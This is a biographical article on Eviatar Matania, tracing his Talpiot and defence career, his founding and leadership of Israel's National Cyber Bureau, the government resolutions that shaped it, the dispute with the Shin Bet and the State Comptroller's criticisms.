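# Eviatar Matania: From Israel's National Cyber Bureau to Tel Aviv University

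## Education and defence service before 2012

Eviatar Matania (born 1966) is a professor at Tel Aviv University who works on national security and technology. He founded Israel's National Cyber Bureau, the cyber policy body in the Prime Minister's Office, and headed it from January 2012 to the end of 2017. He took the job at 45, after spending much of his working life in the army and the Defence Ministry, which publish little about their staff.

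Most of the dates below come from the CV on Tel Aviv University's *פרופ' אביתר מתניה* ("Prof. Eviatar Matania") page. That CV lists no jobs between 1987 and 2002, so the rows for those years, and the one for Maf'at, come from less official biographical accounts.

| Years | Post | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 1984–1987 | Cadet in the Talpiot programme | Israeli army and Hebrew University |
| 1987–1996 | Research and command positions | Israeli army and Defence Ministry |
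| 1997–1999 | Senior analyst and investment manager | Pitango Venture Capital |
| From 2002 (end date unclear) | Director of technological personnel programmes | Maf'at, Defence Ministry |
| 2002–2011 | Adjunct lecturer | Hebrew University |
| 2009–2011 | Research fellow | Yuval Ne'eman Workshop, Tel Aviv University |
| 2012–2017 | Head of the National Cyber Bureau; from 2015 also Director General of the National Cyber Directorate | Prime Minister's Office |
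| 2016–2019 | Adjunct professor | Interdisciplinary Center, Herzliya |
| 2018–2020 | Co-head of the national AI initiative | Appointed by the Prime Minister |
| 2018–2021 | Adjunct professor | Blavatnik School of Government, Oxford |
| 2018 to today | Professor; also a strategic adviser to companies and government bodies | Tel Aviv University |

### Talpiot

Matania enlisted in 1984 and went straight into Talpiot, an army programme whose recruits take a science degree while in the army and then serve in defence research and development. In *Inside the IDF's Super-Secret Elite Brain Trust*, the television producer Jason Gewirtz traces the idea to the war of October 1973, in which Israel lost a fifth of its air force and more than a thousand tanks. Two professors, Shaul Yatziv and Felix Dothan, concluded that the country needed a better way to develop its own weapons. The army showed no interest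 until Rafael Eitan became chief of staff and approved the plan. The universities then hesitated, fearing they would have to give degrees to undeserving soldiers. The Hebrew University of Jerusalem was the first to agree. The programme opened in 1979, according to ISRAEL21c's *The IDF incubator for Israel's future CEOs*.

Cadets do a few weeks of basic training and then study for three years, mainly physics, mathematics and computer science. Between terms they visit dozens of army, air force and navy units, where they find out how heavy an artillery shell is or how a pilot flies a mission. The visits are meant to show cadets how crews use their weapons, so that as engineers they have a better idea of what to build.

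If Talpiot took one class a year from 1979, Matania's was the sixth, and he arrived while the programme was still correcting early mistakes. Gewirtz reports that at the start, 35 per cent of cadets dropped out in the first year because the administrators had set too much work. The recruiters had also chosen cadets on test scores and school grades, and had ended up with clever people who could not work together, so they added group exercises under time pressure, such as listing as many uses as possible for a shoe. By the sixth or seventh year the founders had settled on a selection method, and Talpiot graduates had a say in it.

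The programme introduced its best-known selection stage, an interview before a panel of officers and professors, about ten years after it began. Gewirtz's figures for that stage (5,000 candidates, about 100 interviews, 20 or 25 places) therefore apply to cadets younger than Matania, and ISRAEL21c's figure of at most 60 places for some 10,000 top scorers probably does too. Neither can be used to estimate the odds of admission in 1984.

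Gewirtz also writes that Matania was "known as 'the right hand of Talpiot'", without explaining who called him that or why. The most likely reason is the job he took in 2002, when he became responsible for Talpiot's personnel side. Gewirtz, who admires the programme and has written a book on it, credits Talpiot with Matania's later taste for projects that join several organisations. That may be right, though he offers no evidence beyond the resemblance.

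### Three degrees

Matania earned a BSc in mathematics and physics, with honours, from the Hebrew University in 1987, during his Talpiot years. He then took an MSc in mathematics at Tel Aviv University, also with honours, specialising in game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what someone else decides. He studied for the MSc from 1987 to 1993 and was in defence service throughout.

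Matania's master's thesis on safeguards, dated December 1993, studied how the time at which an inspector intercepts a diversion of material affects the strategies of both the inspector and the plant's operator. Safeguards are checks, best known from the nuclear industry, that an outside inspector uses to make sure the operator is not secretly removing material. The operator knows that the inspector cannot be there all the time. Game theorists treat the situation as a contest in which each side has to plan against the other's best reply.

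An invented example shows why the timing of inspections matters. Suppose the inspector always takes stock at the end of March and can make one extra visit, at the end of either January or February. The operator can divert material at the start of any of the three months, and the next inspection will reveal the diversion.

- If the operator knows that the extra visit falls at the end of February, he diverts at the start of January and has two months before anyone notices.
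- If he knows that it falls at the end of January, he waits until the visit is over, diverts at the start of February, and again has two months.
- If the inspector tosses a coin, the operator gets one month half the time and two months the other half, whether he moves in January or February. That is 1.5 months on average. Waiting until March gets him only one.

The inspector cannot improve on 1.5, because an operator can always hold the average there by tossing his own coin between January and February. Suppose that the operator gains 2 for each undetected month and loses 3.5 if he is caught. Against a predictable visit he comes out ahead by 0.5 (two months at 2, less 3.5). Against the coin toss he loses 0.5 on average, so he does better to stay honest, and the inspector has deterred him without any additional visits. The coin toss changes the moment of interception, which Matania's title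 puts at the centre of the analysis.

*Professor Eviatar Matania*, from the Elrom Center, the air and space research centre he now heads, describes this degree as pure mathematics. The university CV lists it as "mathematics", which better fits a thesis on plant inspections.

Matania changed subject for his doctorate, studying judgment and decision-making at the Hebrew University from 2002 to 2008. Researchers in this branch of psychology study how people actually weigh evidence and make choices, whereas game theorists usually start by assuming a player who calculates correctly. His CV lists his dissertation of March 2008, "Perceptions of Discrimination and Injustice", but does not describe its method or findings, and the official biographies give only the field.

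### From the army to venture capital, 1987–2002

After his first degree, Matania held research and command positions in the army and the Defence Ministry until 1996. That was twelve years after he enlisted, longer than the ten-year minimum Gewirtz gives for Talpiot recruits. An earlier version of his CV on the Tel Aviv University site lists defence work in research and development, management of technological projects, intelligence analysis, and operations research, which uses mathematics to compare possible plans or purchases. The Israel National Cyber Bureau's biography of Matania, then its head, credited him with long experience of national-level R&D projects and systems analysis.

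None of these texts names a unit, a rank or a weapon, presumably because of secrecy. Without such details, outsiders cannot judge what he achieved in those years. The four kinds of work do fit his training, since inspection games and operations research use much the same mathematics.

He then moved into Israel's technology industry, at first in analysis and consulting. From 1997 to 1999 he was a senior analyst and investment manager at Pitango, an Israeli venture capital firm. His official biographies omit the firm's name and the dates. The RSA Conference's *Eviatar Matania* page, a speaker biography for a security industry event, confirms only that he had worked in "the hi-tech and venture capital sector".

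There is almost no record of what Matania did between 1999 and 2002. The earlier CV describes him as a hi-tech executive, entrepreneur and investor, and some of that work may date from these years, but it gives no company names or dates. The Algemeiner's *Jewish 100, 2015* (2015) adds that he co-edited a book on Israeli start-ups, but gives no title or year.

Matania's experience from that period shows in "Financing Defense R&D with Venture Capital?", an article he published in April 2003 in *Maarachot*, the Israeli army's journal. He had returned to defence work about a year earlier, and in the article he asked whether private investors might pay for some of it.

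### Maf'at and its training programmes

In 2002 Matania returned to the defence establishment, at Maf'at, the Defence Ministry's administration for developing weapons and technological infrastructure. Maf'at is best known for missile defence. According to Gewirtz, it developed Arrow against long-range missiles, David's Sling against medium-range ones, and Iron Dome against the short-range rockets that armed groups fire from Gaza. Maf'at also trains scientists and engineers for the defence system's technology units, through programmes described on its *Tracks and Programs* page.

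Matania worked on this second side, as director of technological human capital for Talpiot and for Psagot, a programme dating from 1998 that also trains recruits for defence research. While in the job, he spoke on "The Education System Through the Lens of Talpiot" on 10 May 2005 at the Yuval Ne'eman Workshop, a science and security forum at Tel Aviv University. The workshop's archive, *Past Conferences*, lists him as "Mr. Eviatar Matanya, MAFAT". At other conferences the organisers gave the ranks of serving officers from Maf'at, so the "Mr." suggests that he held the post as a civilian, although some accounts describe it as a return to active service.

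Accounts of his career also credit him with creating two other programmes in this period, Havatzalot and Nahshon, but this is uncertain because the better sources do not fully support it.

Havatzalot ("lilies", after the flower on the Intelligence Corps badge) trains officers for Israel's Military Intelligence. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Jerusalem's Hebrew University to host Military Intelligence program*, it opened in 2005 at the University of Haifa and accepts fewer than 50 cadets a year from thousands of candidates. They spend three years on a bachelor's degree, basic combat training, an officers' course and intelligence training. They graduate as lieutenants and must serve at least six years in intelligence units, where they work in research and in collecting information, often changing units every couple of years. The academic program moved to the Hebrew University in October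 2019. According to The Jewish Press (2019), every cadet there studies Islamic and Middle Eastern studies and a second subject, which can be mathematics, economics, philosophy or computer science. The combination is meant to produce officers who know the region and can also handle abstract problems. Havatzalot resembles Talpiot in form, but focuses on intelligence work instead of weapons research.

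The evidence that Matania created Havatzalot is circumstantial. He was running programmes of this type at Maf'at in the year it opened. In August 2005 he published another article in *Maarachot*, written with an officer who signed as "LC Y.", on adapting the training of intelligence officers to current times. In the earlier CV he also claims to have led elite military-academic programmes, but for "human capital in science and technology", which fits Talpiot and Psagot better than a degree in Middle Eastern studies. Neither version of the CV nor the Bureau's biography mentions Havatzalot, and because these texts were written to present him well, the omission is some evidence against the claim. Havatzalot also belongs to Military Intelligence, not Maf'at, which makes a single founder from Maf'at less likely. He probably helped design the programme, but it is unconfirmed that he created it.

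Nahshon is a school programme, and the evidence there is even thinner. Israel's Ministry of Education's *תכנית נחשון* (2015) describes special science classes in upper secondary schools for talented pupils who the ministry hopes will become leaders. A sister programme serves younger pupils. The classes follow the ordinary curriculum but spend one full day a week on Nahshon's own activities, which cover learning, character and values. A teacher called an "educator-leader" runs the class, and teams of pupils prepare much of the material and teach it to the others.

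The ministry says that Nahshon takes its approach to education from Talpiot and that Talpiot is a partner in the work, but it does not mention Matania. His 2005 lecture shows that he was already looking at Israel's schools from Talpiot's point of view. He was also well placed to start such a scheme, but this is far from proof that he did.

### Teaching, and the years before the Bureau

Matania also taught at the Hebrew University from 2002 to 2011, and for the first six of those years he was a doctoral student there. He taught executive MBA students two courses, one on strategy and psychology in decision-making and the other on venture capital. He also taught national security topics to undergraduates in an excellence programme. The earlier CV lists Talpiot, which he had come through himself, among the programmes he lectured in, so some of his students were Talpiot cadets.

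It is unclear when he left Maf'at. The earlier CV puts his work in the technology industry after the training programmes, whereas his years at Pitango were well before 2002. Both versions could be right if he went into business twice, and a second period there would help fill the years after 2005. Whoever wrote the CV may also have simply grouped the defence jobs together and listed the commercial ones after them. The 2003 article on venture capital shows only that he knew the field early. There are few firm dates for the later 2000s: an article on the national intelligence estimate, written with Amos Gilboa, in September 2006, and the doctorate in March 2008.

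From 2009 to 2011 he was a research fellow at the Yuval Ne'eman Workshop, where he had lectured four years earlier. Isaac Ben-Israel, a retired general and former head of Maf'at, had founded the workshop and headed it. In April 2010 it held a conference on information warfare, with talks on attacks against critical infrastructure and on the defence of government networks. That November the Prime Minister ordered a task force on national cyber policy. Ben-Israel led the task force, which recommended setting up the Bureau. Matania was therefore working at Ben-Israel's workshop when the idea for the Bureau was being developed. It is unclear from his CVs and official biographies whether he had any part in the task force, or what his main job was when the government picked him to head the Bureau in 2011.

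## Founding the National Cyber Bureau, 2011–2014

Matania had a small part in the task force. The membership lists at the back of *The National Cyber Initiative* (2011), the task force's report to the Prime Minister, list him as a member of the subcommittee for academic benefits and as head of the Talpiot field at Maf'at. So in the spring of 2011 he was still working for the Defence Ministry, or had returned to it, while holding his fellowship at Ben-Israel's workshop.

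### How Israel protected computers before the Bureau

The government started with its own offices, launching Tehila in 1997 to give ministries a protected internet connection and secure website hosting. On 11 December 2002 a committee of ministers went much further and adopted Resolution B/84, which covered organisations whose computers were essential to the country. The resolution gave the main professional role to the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service.

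*Cyberdefense Policy of Israel* (Tabansky, 2013) describes how Israel protected its critical systems. A steering committee decided which systems counted as critical. A unit inside the Shin Bet, the National Information Security Authority (NISA), assessed the threats, set standards and told each organisation how to protect itself. The organisation paid for the protection and had to share information with its regulator. The first list covered over a dozen organisations, some of them private companies.

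Using the army, the obvious alternative, would have raised legal and ethical problems because soldiers would have been supervising the computers of civilian companies. Israeli law already let the Shin Bet act in civilian matters for security reasons. NISA grew out of an existing Shin Bet unit that looked after information security at embassies and state-owned companies.

By 2010 the weak point was the civilian systems that were not on the protected list. Ram Levi, the task force's secretary, gives hospitals, clinics, local councils and gas plants as examples in *The Fifth Fighting Space*. The 2002 rules judged each system separately. No clinic qualified for protection, because the country can manage without any one of them, but an attack that stopped hundreds at once would do serious harm. According to the task force's report, the army looked after defence infrastructure and NISA looked after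 critical infrastructure, but no national body had powers over the rest of the civilian sector.

### Ben-Israel's task force

Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu first asked his National Security Council to review the policy. Tabansky writes that it apparently never did, and Netanyahu turned to Ben-Israel, who chaired the National Council for Research and Development. Ben-Israel accepted in August 2010 and was formally appointed on 17 November. More than 80 people then worked for about six months in eight subcommittees. The wider group included the head of Maf'at, the head of NISA, senior Finance Ministry officials and the commander of Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit. Their goal was to put Israel among the world's five leading cyber powers by 2015.

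Their first recommendation was for a policy bureau and an operational body. The bureau would replace the steering committee and draw up a national approach to defence. The operational body would protect the civilian sector, and could be either a new organisation or an existing one, such as NISA, with wider powers.

The case for the bureau came mainly from the subcommittee on regulating the protection of vital systems, which found that the steering committee had struggled to do its job. Matania served on a different subcommittee, which dealt with universities and called for more cyber research, more teaching and more joint work with the army and industry, all of which he would soon fund.

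Netanyahu announced the plan on 18 May 2011. According to Globes' *Gov't sets up national cybernetic taskforce*, his office justified it by citing an attack that shut down the Bank of Israel's website in 2008 and a wave of attacks on many Israeli sites in June 2010, after the Turkish flotilla incident. These attacks hit websites and were far less serious than a power grid failure. Ben-Israel hinted at others but would not discuss them, so the public case for the Bureau rested mostly on possible future attacks. In July he told a committee of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, that the country had no adequate response to targeted attacks on civilians. Globes' *Israel vulnerable to cyber attack on civilian targets* (2011) adds that his team wanted a budget of NIS 100 million (new shekels) for the Bureau.

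### Resolution 3611

On 7 August 2011, the Government of Israel adopted Resolution 3611, *Advancing National Cyberspace Capabilities* (2011). The resolution enacted only the first half of the recommendation. It established the Bureau to advise the Prime Minister and the government, recommend national policy and promote its implementation, but gave it no operational force of its own to defend networks.

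The resolution lists 19 goals, many of which are to "promote", "advance" or "encourage" things such as research, industry, education and legislation. A few more concrete goals required the Bureau to define the "threat of reference" each year, meaning the kind of attack the country should prepare for. The Bureau also had to run exercises, assemble an intelligence picture from the various agencies, publish warnings and plan for emergencies.

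The resolution did not apply to the army, the police, the Shin Bet, the Mossad (the foreign intelligence service) or the defence establishment, and the Bureau had to negotiate separate arrangements with them. The Bureau's advice to ministers on foreign affairs and security had to go through the National Security Council.

The Bureau's strongest power was to decide which public body was responsible for a subject, but only where nobody was clearly in charge or too many bodies were working without coordination. If no one was responsible for the computers of small clinics, for example, the Bureau could assign them to the Health Ministry, and the decision would normally take effect within 30 days of publication. If the ministry objected in writing, the assignment was suspended until the Prime Minister ruled on it or took it to the ministers, which he had up to 120 days to do. The Bureau therefore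 depended on Netanyahu's support in any serious dispute.

That made its place in the government important. The head reported directly to the Prime Minister, an arrangement that the Prime Minister was to re-examine within two years. The other terms of the post were:

- The Prime Minister chose the head, for three years, and could extend the term by another three.
- The government waived the public tender that civil service posts normally require, for this one appointment.
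- The head had to be a specialist with experience in cyber matters and pass a security clearance.
- Pay and conditions matched those of a ministry's director-general.

For the rest of 2011 the Bureau could spend no more than NIS 4.5 million.

### Matania's appointment

Netanyahu picked Matania late in 2011, and the government had approved the choice by mid-December. The tender was waived, so Matania did not compete openly against other candidates. Ben-Israel very likely helped, since he knew Matania from the workshop and the task force, and the resolution required the new head to base his work plan on Ben-Israel's principles. But no document shows that Ben-Israel recommended Matania.

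It is also unclear from the public record how Matania met the requirement for cyber experience. His known work was in training programmes, game theory, decision-making and venture capital. He may have gained cyber experience in secret defence work. Netanyahu may also have wanted someone who could get universities, companies and the army to work together, which was much of what the resolution required. Matania had done that kind of work at Maf'at.

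Sources date Matania's appointment to either 2011 or 2012, and both dates are defensible. Kahan (2017), in *Head of Israel's National Cyber Bureau to Step Down*, gives 2011, the year Netanyahu chose him. The RSA Conference biography gives 2012, the year he started. Under the resolution, the Bureau could not begin work until it had a head, so both started on 1 January 2012. His CV from Tel Aviv University gives both dates. He served the full six years that the terms allowed.

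### Money and programmes

On 6 June 2012 Matania told a conference at Tel Aviv University that Netanyahu had approved the Bureau's budget and work plan. According to diplomacy.co.il (2012), the plan included a national situation room, a committee on regulation with members from all sectors, and NIS 50 million for scholarships and research, shared with the Science Ministry. JTA's *Israel opens up about national cyber plans* notes that Defence Minister Ehud Barak had just acknowledged for the first time that Israel carried out offensive cyber operations. Barak's statement probably drew most of the attention that day, but offensive operations were not part of the Bureau's job.

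The Israel National Cyber Bureau later put sums on four programmes, each run with another public body.

| Programme | Purpose | Partner | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidma | Research and development in cyber defence companies | Chief Scientist, Ministry of Industry | NIS 80 million over two years from 2013 |
| Masad | Technology with both civilian and defence uses | Maf'at | NIS 10 million, 2012–2013 |
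| Research fund | Academic work on cyber security | Science Ministry | NIS 32 million, 2012–2014 |
| Scholarships | Students taking advanced degrees | Science Ministry | NIS 16 million, 2012–2014 |

The last two add up to NIS 48 million, so they are almost certainly the 50 million that Matania had announced. The Bureau did not say how much of each sum came from its partner.

The size of the whole budget is much less certain. Tabansky reports NIS 2.5 billion over five years, or about 500 million a year. If their budgets are spread evenly over time, the four programmes come to about NIS 61 million in 2013, the only year all four were running. Staff, the situation room and classified projects would add to that, but hardly enough to reach 500 million. Tabansky gives no source for his figure. It may be the whole government's planned spending on cyber matters, in which case it is little help in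 estimating how much money Matania controlled.

The Bureau also supported Magshimim Leumit, a three-year programme that teaches computing and cyber skills to outstanding pupils aged 16 to 18 from Israel's outlying areas. The programme resembled Matania's earlier work at Maf'at, but it served younger people and its link to army service was less direct than Talpiot's. A separate committee began to define the cyber professions, a first step towards deciding who is qualified to practise them.

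The Bureau had to persuade the universities, since the resolution only told its head to ask the Council for Higher Education, which oversees them, and its budgeting committee to examine the idea of a cyber research centre. Several centres opened during Matania's term, including the Blavatnik centre at Tel Aviv University, the Federmann centre at the Hebrew University and one at Ben-Gurion University. Biographies credit him with helping to set them up but give no sums, so the Bureau's share of the cost is unclear. Supercomputing made less progress. The task force had made it one of its three main questions and wanted a national centre, but the Bureau's account of its first year includes no supercomputing project.

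In public, Matania described the Bureau's work as an investment as much as a defence. When he briefed the Cabinet in 2012, he called cyber attacks a broad threat to human society, but "also an economic opportunity", according to Yeshiva World News. He argued that the more Israel put into universities and industry, the more it would get back in money and security. His description was closer to the Bureau's work than the "digital Iron Dome" Netanyahu spoke of at the same meeting. That image was misleading, because the Bureau could pay for research into defences but could not intercept an attack.

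### Work abroad

The Bureau's tasks also included foreign cooperation, under a procedure it had to agree on with the Foreign Ministry. In its first year it reported building ties with friendly countries, which it did not name, for purposes such as sharing information and joint research. Matania said in June 2012 that he wanted Israel to join all the important international treaties in the field.

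The United States became the most visible partner, mostly after 2014. Some biographies credit Matania with setting up the framework for cooperation between the two countries. His CV from Tel Aviv University lists an informal meeting in March 2017 with Senator Mike Rounds, who chaired the Senate's subcommittee on cyber security in the armed forces. In June he held a public discussion in Tel Aviv with Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, and in September he met informally with Senator Ron Johnson of the homeland security committee. The Senate meetings show that he had access in Washington, but the CV doesn't mention any results for Israel.

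### Regulation and the late defence concept

The Bureau's longest delay was in proposing a comprehensive concept for defending Israel's cyberspace. Resolution 3611 gave it 120 days from the start of its work, until about the end of April 2012. Israel's State Comptroller (2016), the government's auditor, found that the Bureau missed this deadline and that the government did not settle who was responsible for what until February 2015. The delay held up new laws and most of the organisational changes that depended on them.

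The resolution itself was probably part of the cause. The concept had to replace the 2002 arrangement, in which the Shin Bet had the central role, but any change to NISA's powers had to be coordinated with the head of the Shin Bet and follow his recommendation. Matania was therefore negotiating with an agency about its own authority, and he could not overrule it.

Regulation moved slowly too. In August 2012 the Bureau recommended working through ministries that already supervised their own sectors. This was sensible given the Bureau's lack of power, since a ministry that licenses companies can also impose requirements on their computers. But when the Comptroller finished the main audit in July 2015, some of these regulators had still not started work on cyber security. The Bureau and the Shin Bet were each helping regulators separately, with no sign that the Bureau had coordinated the work.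 The Bureau also had not finished mapping civilian cyberspace, so it could not identify which organisations most needed protection.

One criticism may apply to Matania personally. The Comptroller found that, up to December 2014, the heads of the steering committee had never given ministers the required reports on critical systems. The resolution gave the head of the Bureau the National Security Adviser's role in the 2002 arrangement, which apparently made him chairman of that committee. If Matania was chairman from 2012, he held the post for three of the years without reports.

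The auditors accepted that the Bureau had widened and deepened the government's work on cyber security. It moved faster on grants and scholarships, which required a willing partner and a budget, than on measures that required changing another agency's powers. Housen-Couriel (2017), in *National Cyber Security Organisation Israel*, adds that by late 2016 the Bureau had still not published a single document setting out national cyber policy.

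Israel also still lacked the operational body that the task force had wanted in 2011. In September 2014, Netanyahu decided to create one, the future National Cyber Security Authority, and told Matania to set it up. Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced the decision in *New National Authority for Operative Cyber Defense* (2014).

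## The cyber defence authority, the merger and his departure, 2014–2017

Netanyahu's September 2014 decision ended what The Jerusalem Post called a year-long battle between government agencies. The Bureau and the Shin Bet both wanted the job of protecting companies and institutions not on the list of critical systems, and whichever got it could expect a large budget.

### The dispute with the Shin Bet

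The companies in question included the drug maker Teva, the food company Osem and the airline El Al, according to Ravid (2014) in *Israeli security agencies in turf battle over cyber war; Netanyahu to decide*. Serious damage to any of them could hurt the economy. Resolution 3611 had not settled how to divide responsibilities between the two agencies.

Matania and his staff proposed a new state agency under the Bureau to put up "virtual walls" around hundreds of thousands of organisations. They argued that without it, the Shin Bet would end up inside civilian firms' computers. In Al-Monitor's *How Israel balances cyber security, privacy* (2015), Ben-Israel also cited privacy as the reason to keep the new agency out of the Shin Bet's control.

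The Shin Bet replied that defences alone were not enough. It wanted to deal with hackers as it dealt with terrorists, by acting while they were still organising and planning. This was a serious argument, because the Bureau had no intelligence capability of its own and could do little about an attack before it happened.

Netanyahu had a position paper from each side and asked for three more opinions. Yaakov Amidror, his National Security Adviser, backed the Bureau. Amidror's successor, Yossi Cohen, who had been deputy head of the Mossad, backed the Shin Bet in full. Netanyahu then asked Ben-Israel, whose team sided with the Bureau. The team included people from all the institutions involved, but Ben-Israel was hardly neutral, since he had written Resolution 3611. While the two sides waited, the Bureau started building a national monitoring centre separate from the Shin Bet's cyber unit, and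 the Shin Bet spent more on its own cyber work.

On 21 September 2014 Netanyahu told the Cabinet that he was creating the equivalent of an air force against new threats and would not rely on existing agencies. He gave Matania 60 days to bring a plan to the Security Cabinet, Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported. The full Cabinet approved a plan on 15 February 2015.

### Resolutions 2443 and 2444

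The Government of Israel's *Advancing the National Preparedness for Cyber Security* (2015), or Resolution 2444, created the National Cyber Security Authority and put it and the Bureau under a joint National Cyber Directorate in the Prime Minister's Office.

The Authority was to deal with attacks as they happened, help organisations prepare for them, and run a national CERT (Cyber Event Readiness Team), an assistance centre for the whole economy. The Bureau remained responsible for policy, strategy and building national capabilities, but lost five of its tasks from 2011. Matania headed both the Bureau and the Directorate. Buki Carmeli became head of the Authority almost a year after the resolution, and the Authority began work in April 2016.

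Carmeli was fully responsible for the Authority's operations and staff, while Matania approved its work plans. Matania could therefore ask for more work on hospitals in the coming year, for example, but presumably could not direct the response to an attack on one. The resolution did not specify the extent of Matania's control. It also added an advisory committee of up to five people for the Prime Minister. Chachko (2017), in *Cyber Reform in Israel at an Impasse*, lists both arrangements as likely sources of friction.

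The clauses on the Shin Bet were harder to reconcile. One required the Bureau to plan the transfer of critical computer systems from the Shin Bet to the Authority within three years of the Authority's creation. Another barred both new bodies from handling anything under the Shin Bet's statutory authority. The Shin Bet and the Authority signed a memorandum of understanding in June 2016, and in August the Knesset passed a temporary amendment to allow the transfer. The Authority took over most of this work, but the Shin Bet kept responsibility for the main telecommunications companies. NIDS, a Japanese defence research institute, lists Bezeq, Pelephone, Hot and the submarine cable operator MedNautilus among them.

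Resolution 2443, the Government of Israel's *Advancing National Regulation and Governmental Leadership in Cyber Security* (2015), covered regulation and the government's own computers. It followed the Bureau's 2012 advice to work through existing regulators. Each ministry that supervised organisations exposed to cyber threats had to set up a unit to guide those organisations. A separate unit in the Authority would regulate the people and companies that sell cyber security.

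The ministries' own obligations were more exact:

- They had to spend at least 8 per cent of their IT budgets on cyber security. A director-general could go down to 6 per cent in special circumstances, with written reasons. For a ministry with an IT budget of NIS 50 million, that meant NIS 4 million, or at the very least 3 million.
- Their headquarters and regional offices had two years to meet an international standard for information security, ISO 27001.
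- New staff in cyber security had to meet professional requirements, and existing staff had up to five years to do so.

A new government unit called YAHAV was to guide the ministries and check that they complied. It got four posts for 2015 and three more for 2016, very few to cover the whole civilian government.

### The three-layer framework

*A Three-Layer Framework for a Comprehensive National Cybersecurity Strategy* (Matania, Yoffe and Mashkautsan, 2016), published in the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*, sets out the thinking behind this system and divides the work into robustness, resilience and national defence. Matania explained the layers to Defense News in July 2016, in an interview summarised in *Head of Israel's Cyber Authority* (Speyer, 2016). He also explained them in a talk covered in The CyberWire's *Elements of a National Cyber Security Strategy*.

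| Layer | When it applies | Who acts | What the state does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | All the time | Each organisation | Regulates, advises, offers incentives |
| Resilience | After someone discovers a weakness or an attack | The organisation, with outside help | Shares information, analyses attacks, helps with recovery |
| National defence | During a major campaign | The Authority against the attack; security agencies against the attacker | Runs the defence, investigates, retaliates |

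Matania compared the first two layers to public health, in which people wash their hands and get vaccinated, the state supplies clean water, and hospitals treat those who fall ill anyway. He said that these two layers, if built properly, would deal with 95 per cent of threats, but he gave no source for the figure. It is a share of threats, not of damage, and the remaining 5 per cent are well-planned campaigns that could easily do more harm than all the rest.

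An invented attack on a hospital in late 2016 shows how the layers fit together.

**Robustness.** Months before the attack, the Health Ministry's cyber unit tells hospitals to install updates promptly and keep copies of patient records offline. This hospital does both, and most of the malicious emails it receives do no harm.

**Resilience.** One night an employee opens an attachment, and a program starts encrypting the X-ray department's files. The hospital disconnects the department, switches to paper and restores the files from backups. It also reports the attack to the national CERT, whose analysts work out how to recognise the program, then warn other hospitals.

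**National defence.** By morning, five more hospitals have found the same program, which reached them all through one software supplier. The head of the Authority now treats the attacks as a single campaign. His staff help the hospitals contain it and ask the supplier to shut its connections, without waiting to learn who is behind it. Meanwhile, the intelligence agencies look for the attackers. The police take over the investigation if the attackers are criminals. If a foreign state sent them, the government may call on the army to retaliate.

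The Authority had the job of stopping the campaign, but if the supplier refused to hand over a server for examination, no cyber law set out what the Authority could make a private company do. Globes' *State Comptroller* reported a later audit's warning that this gap could still discourage staff from taking computers away for testing.

By separating the attack from the attacker, Matania was also answering the Shin Bet. He said in the talk that it was "unhelpful to think in terms of actors", because the threat keeps shifting. That holds for the hospital's repairs, which are the same whoever wrote the program, but less well for early warning, where knowing that a particular group is preparing to attack hospitals could save a day or more. The framework therefore depends on the intelligence agencies passing on what they know quickly. Resolution 2444 set up a forum under the head of the Authority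 to coordinate their joint work, with the details in a secret annex.

### The State Comptroller's report

On 1 November 2016 the State Comptroller published the audit that had found the Bureau so late with its defence concept. *Special report* (Bob, Gravé-Lazi and Udasin, 2016) summarised the audit as showing a country "woefully unprepared" for the growing threat. The Comptroller said more mildly that, outside a few areas such as critical infrastructure, the state was organising too slowly for the threat it faced. Even some of the critical organisations were behind in meeting the Shin Bet's security requirements.

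The auditors also criticised how the government had made its decision in February 2015. The papers ministers received beforehand described no alternative to the proposed plan. Staff had not costed the options for who should be responsible, and the draft resolutions did not state the full cost. The obvious alternative was to leave the job with the Shin Bet, as Cohen had recommended. Ministers may have known his view, but they had no written comparison of the two options.

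The Bureau then missed several of the deadlines in the new resolution:

- It had not given Netanyahu the plan for moving critical systems out of the Shin Bet, due by August 2015.
- The draft cyber law, due the same month, was still unfinished at the start of 2016.
- By January 2016 it had not proposed a full structure for the Authority, which it should have agreed with the Finance Ministry and the Civil Service Commission by March 2015.

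The auditors also objected to how the Authority's staff were hired. The government had waived public tenders for professional posts, citing urgency and the need for security clearance. The auditors said the Authority was partly civilian and the plan allowed a long time to fill most of the posts, so there was room for open competition. Matania had got his own job through a similar waiver.

The deadlines were probably too tight. Six months is not long to draft a law that affects the Shin Bet's powers, and the auditors called the process complex and sensitive. They also found the resolution unclear about who had which powers. These difficulties are a weaker excuse for the unfinished map of civilian cyberspace, which was the Bureau's own job and still had no work plan or completion date. The Comptroller's published summary includes no reply from the Bureau.

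The main audit ended well before the Authority opened, so it assesses the planning and provides almost no evidence of how the Authority performed. A Knesset subcommittee also kept parts of the chapter secret.

### The case for a central authority, and the fight over the law

The Authority was less than a year old when Matania, Yoffe and Goldstein (2017) made a general argument for bodies of its kind in *Structuring the national cyber defence*. They describe three phases that most countries have already gone through in organising cyber security, and argue for a fourth, in which one civilian body with its own operational capabilities defends the national cyberspace. They call it a Central Cyber Authority and discuss how it should work with regulators, the police and the intelligence agencies. They start from the premises that governments built their existing agencies for conventional threats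 and that any new structure must also protect civil rights.

At the talk, Matania said that in most countries, anyone who asks who is responsible for cyber security "get[s] a list". This was largely true of Israel before 2015. If the same attack had hit a power company, an army base and a clinic, the Shin Bet would have dealt with the power company and the army with the base, while the clinic would have been largely on its own. A central body would have been more likely to notice that all three had been hit by the same attack.

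But describing a central authority as the next phase of evolution makes a disputed choice sound inevitable. Matania acknowledged that most countries had instead built up capabilities within separate agencies and sectors. He was also recommending a model that he was putting in place. The case for a central authority is stronger in a small country, where one body can realistically know all the important organisations, and Matania suggested that smaller countries might find Israel's approach especially useful.

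In April 2017 four of Israel's security chiefs wrote to Netanyahu and the ministers to oppose the Bureau's draft of the cyber law. Ynet's *Senior security officials oppose establishment of cyber bureau* lists them as Cohen, by then head of the Mossad; Nadav Argaman, head of the Shin Bet; Yair Golan, the army's deputy chief of staff; and Udi Adam, director-general of the Defence Ministry. They wrote that the draft ignored their agencies' existing powers and gave the Authority broad powers without a clear purpose. They wanted the government to drop the draft and negotiate a new one.

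Two days after the letter became public, Netanyahu's office announced that the Authority had stopped an attack on 120 Israeli institutions, officials and other individuals. Chachko calls the announcement unusual. The timing suggests that Netanyahu's office wanted to show that the Authority was useful.

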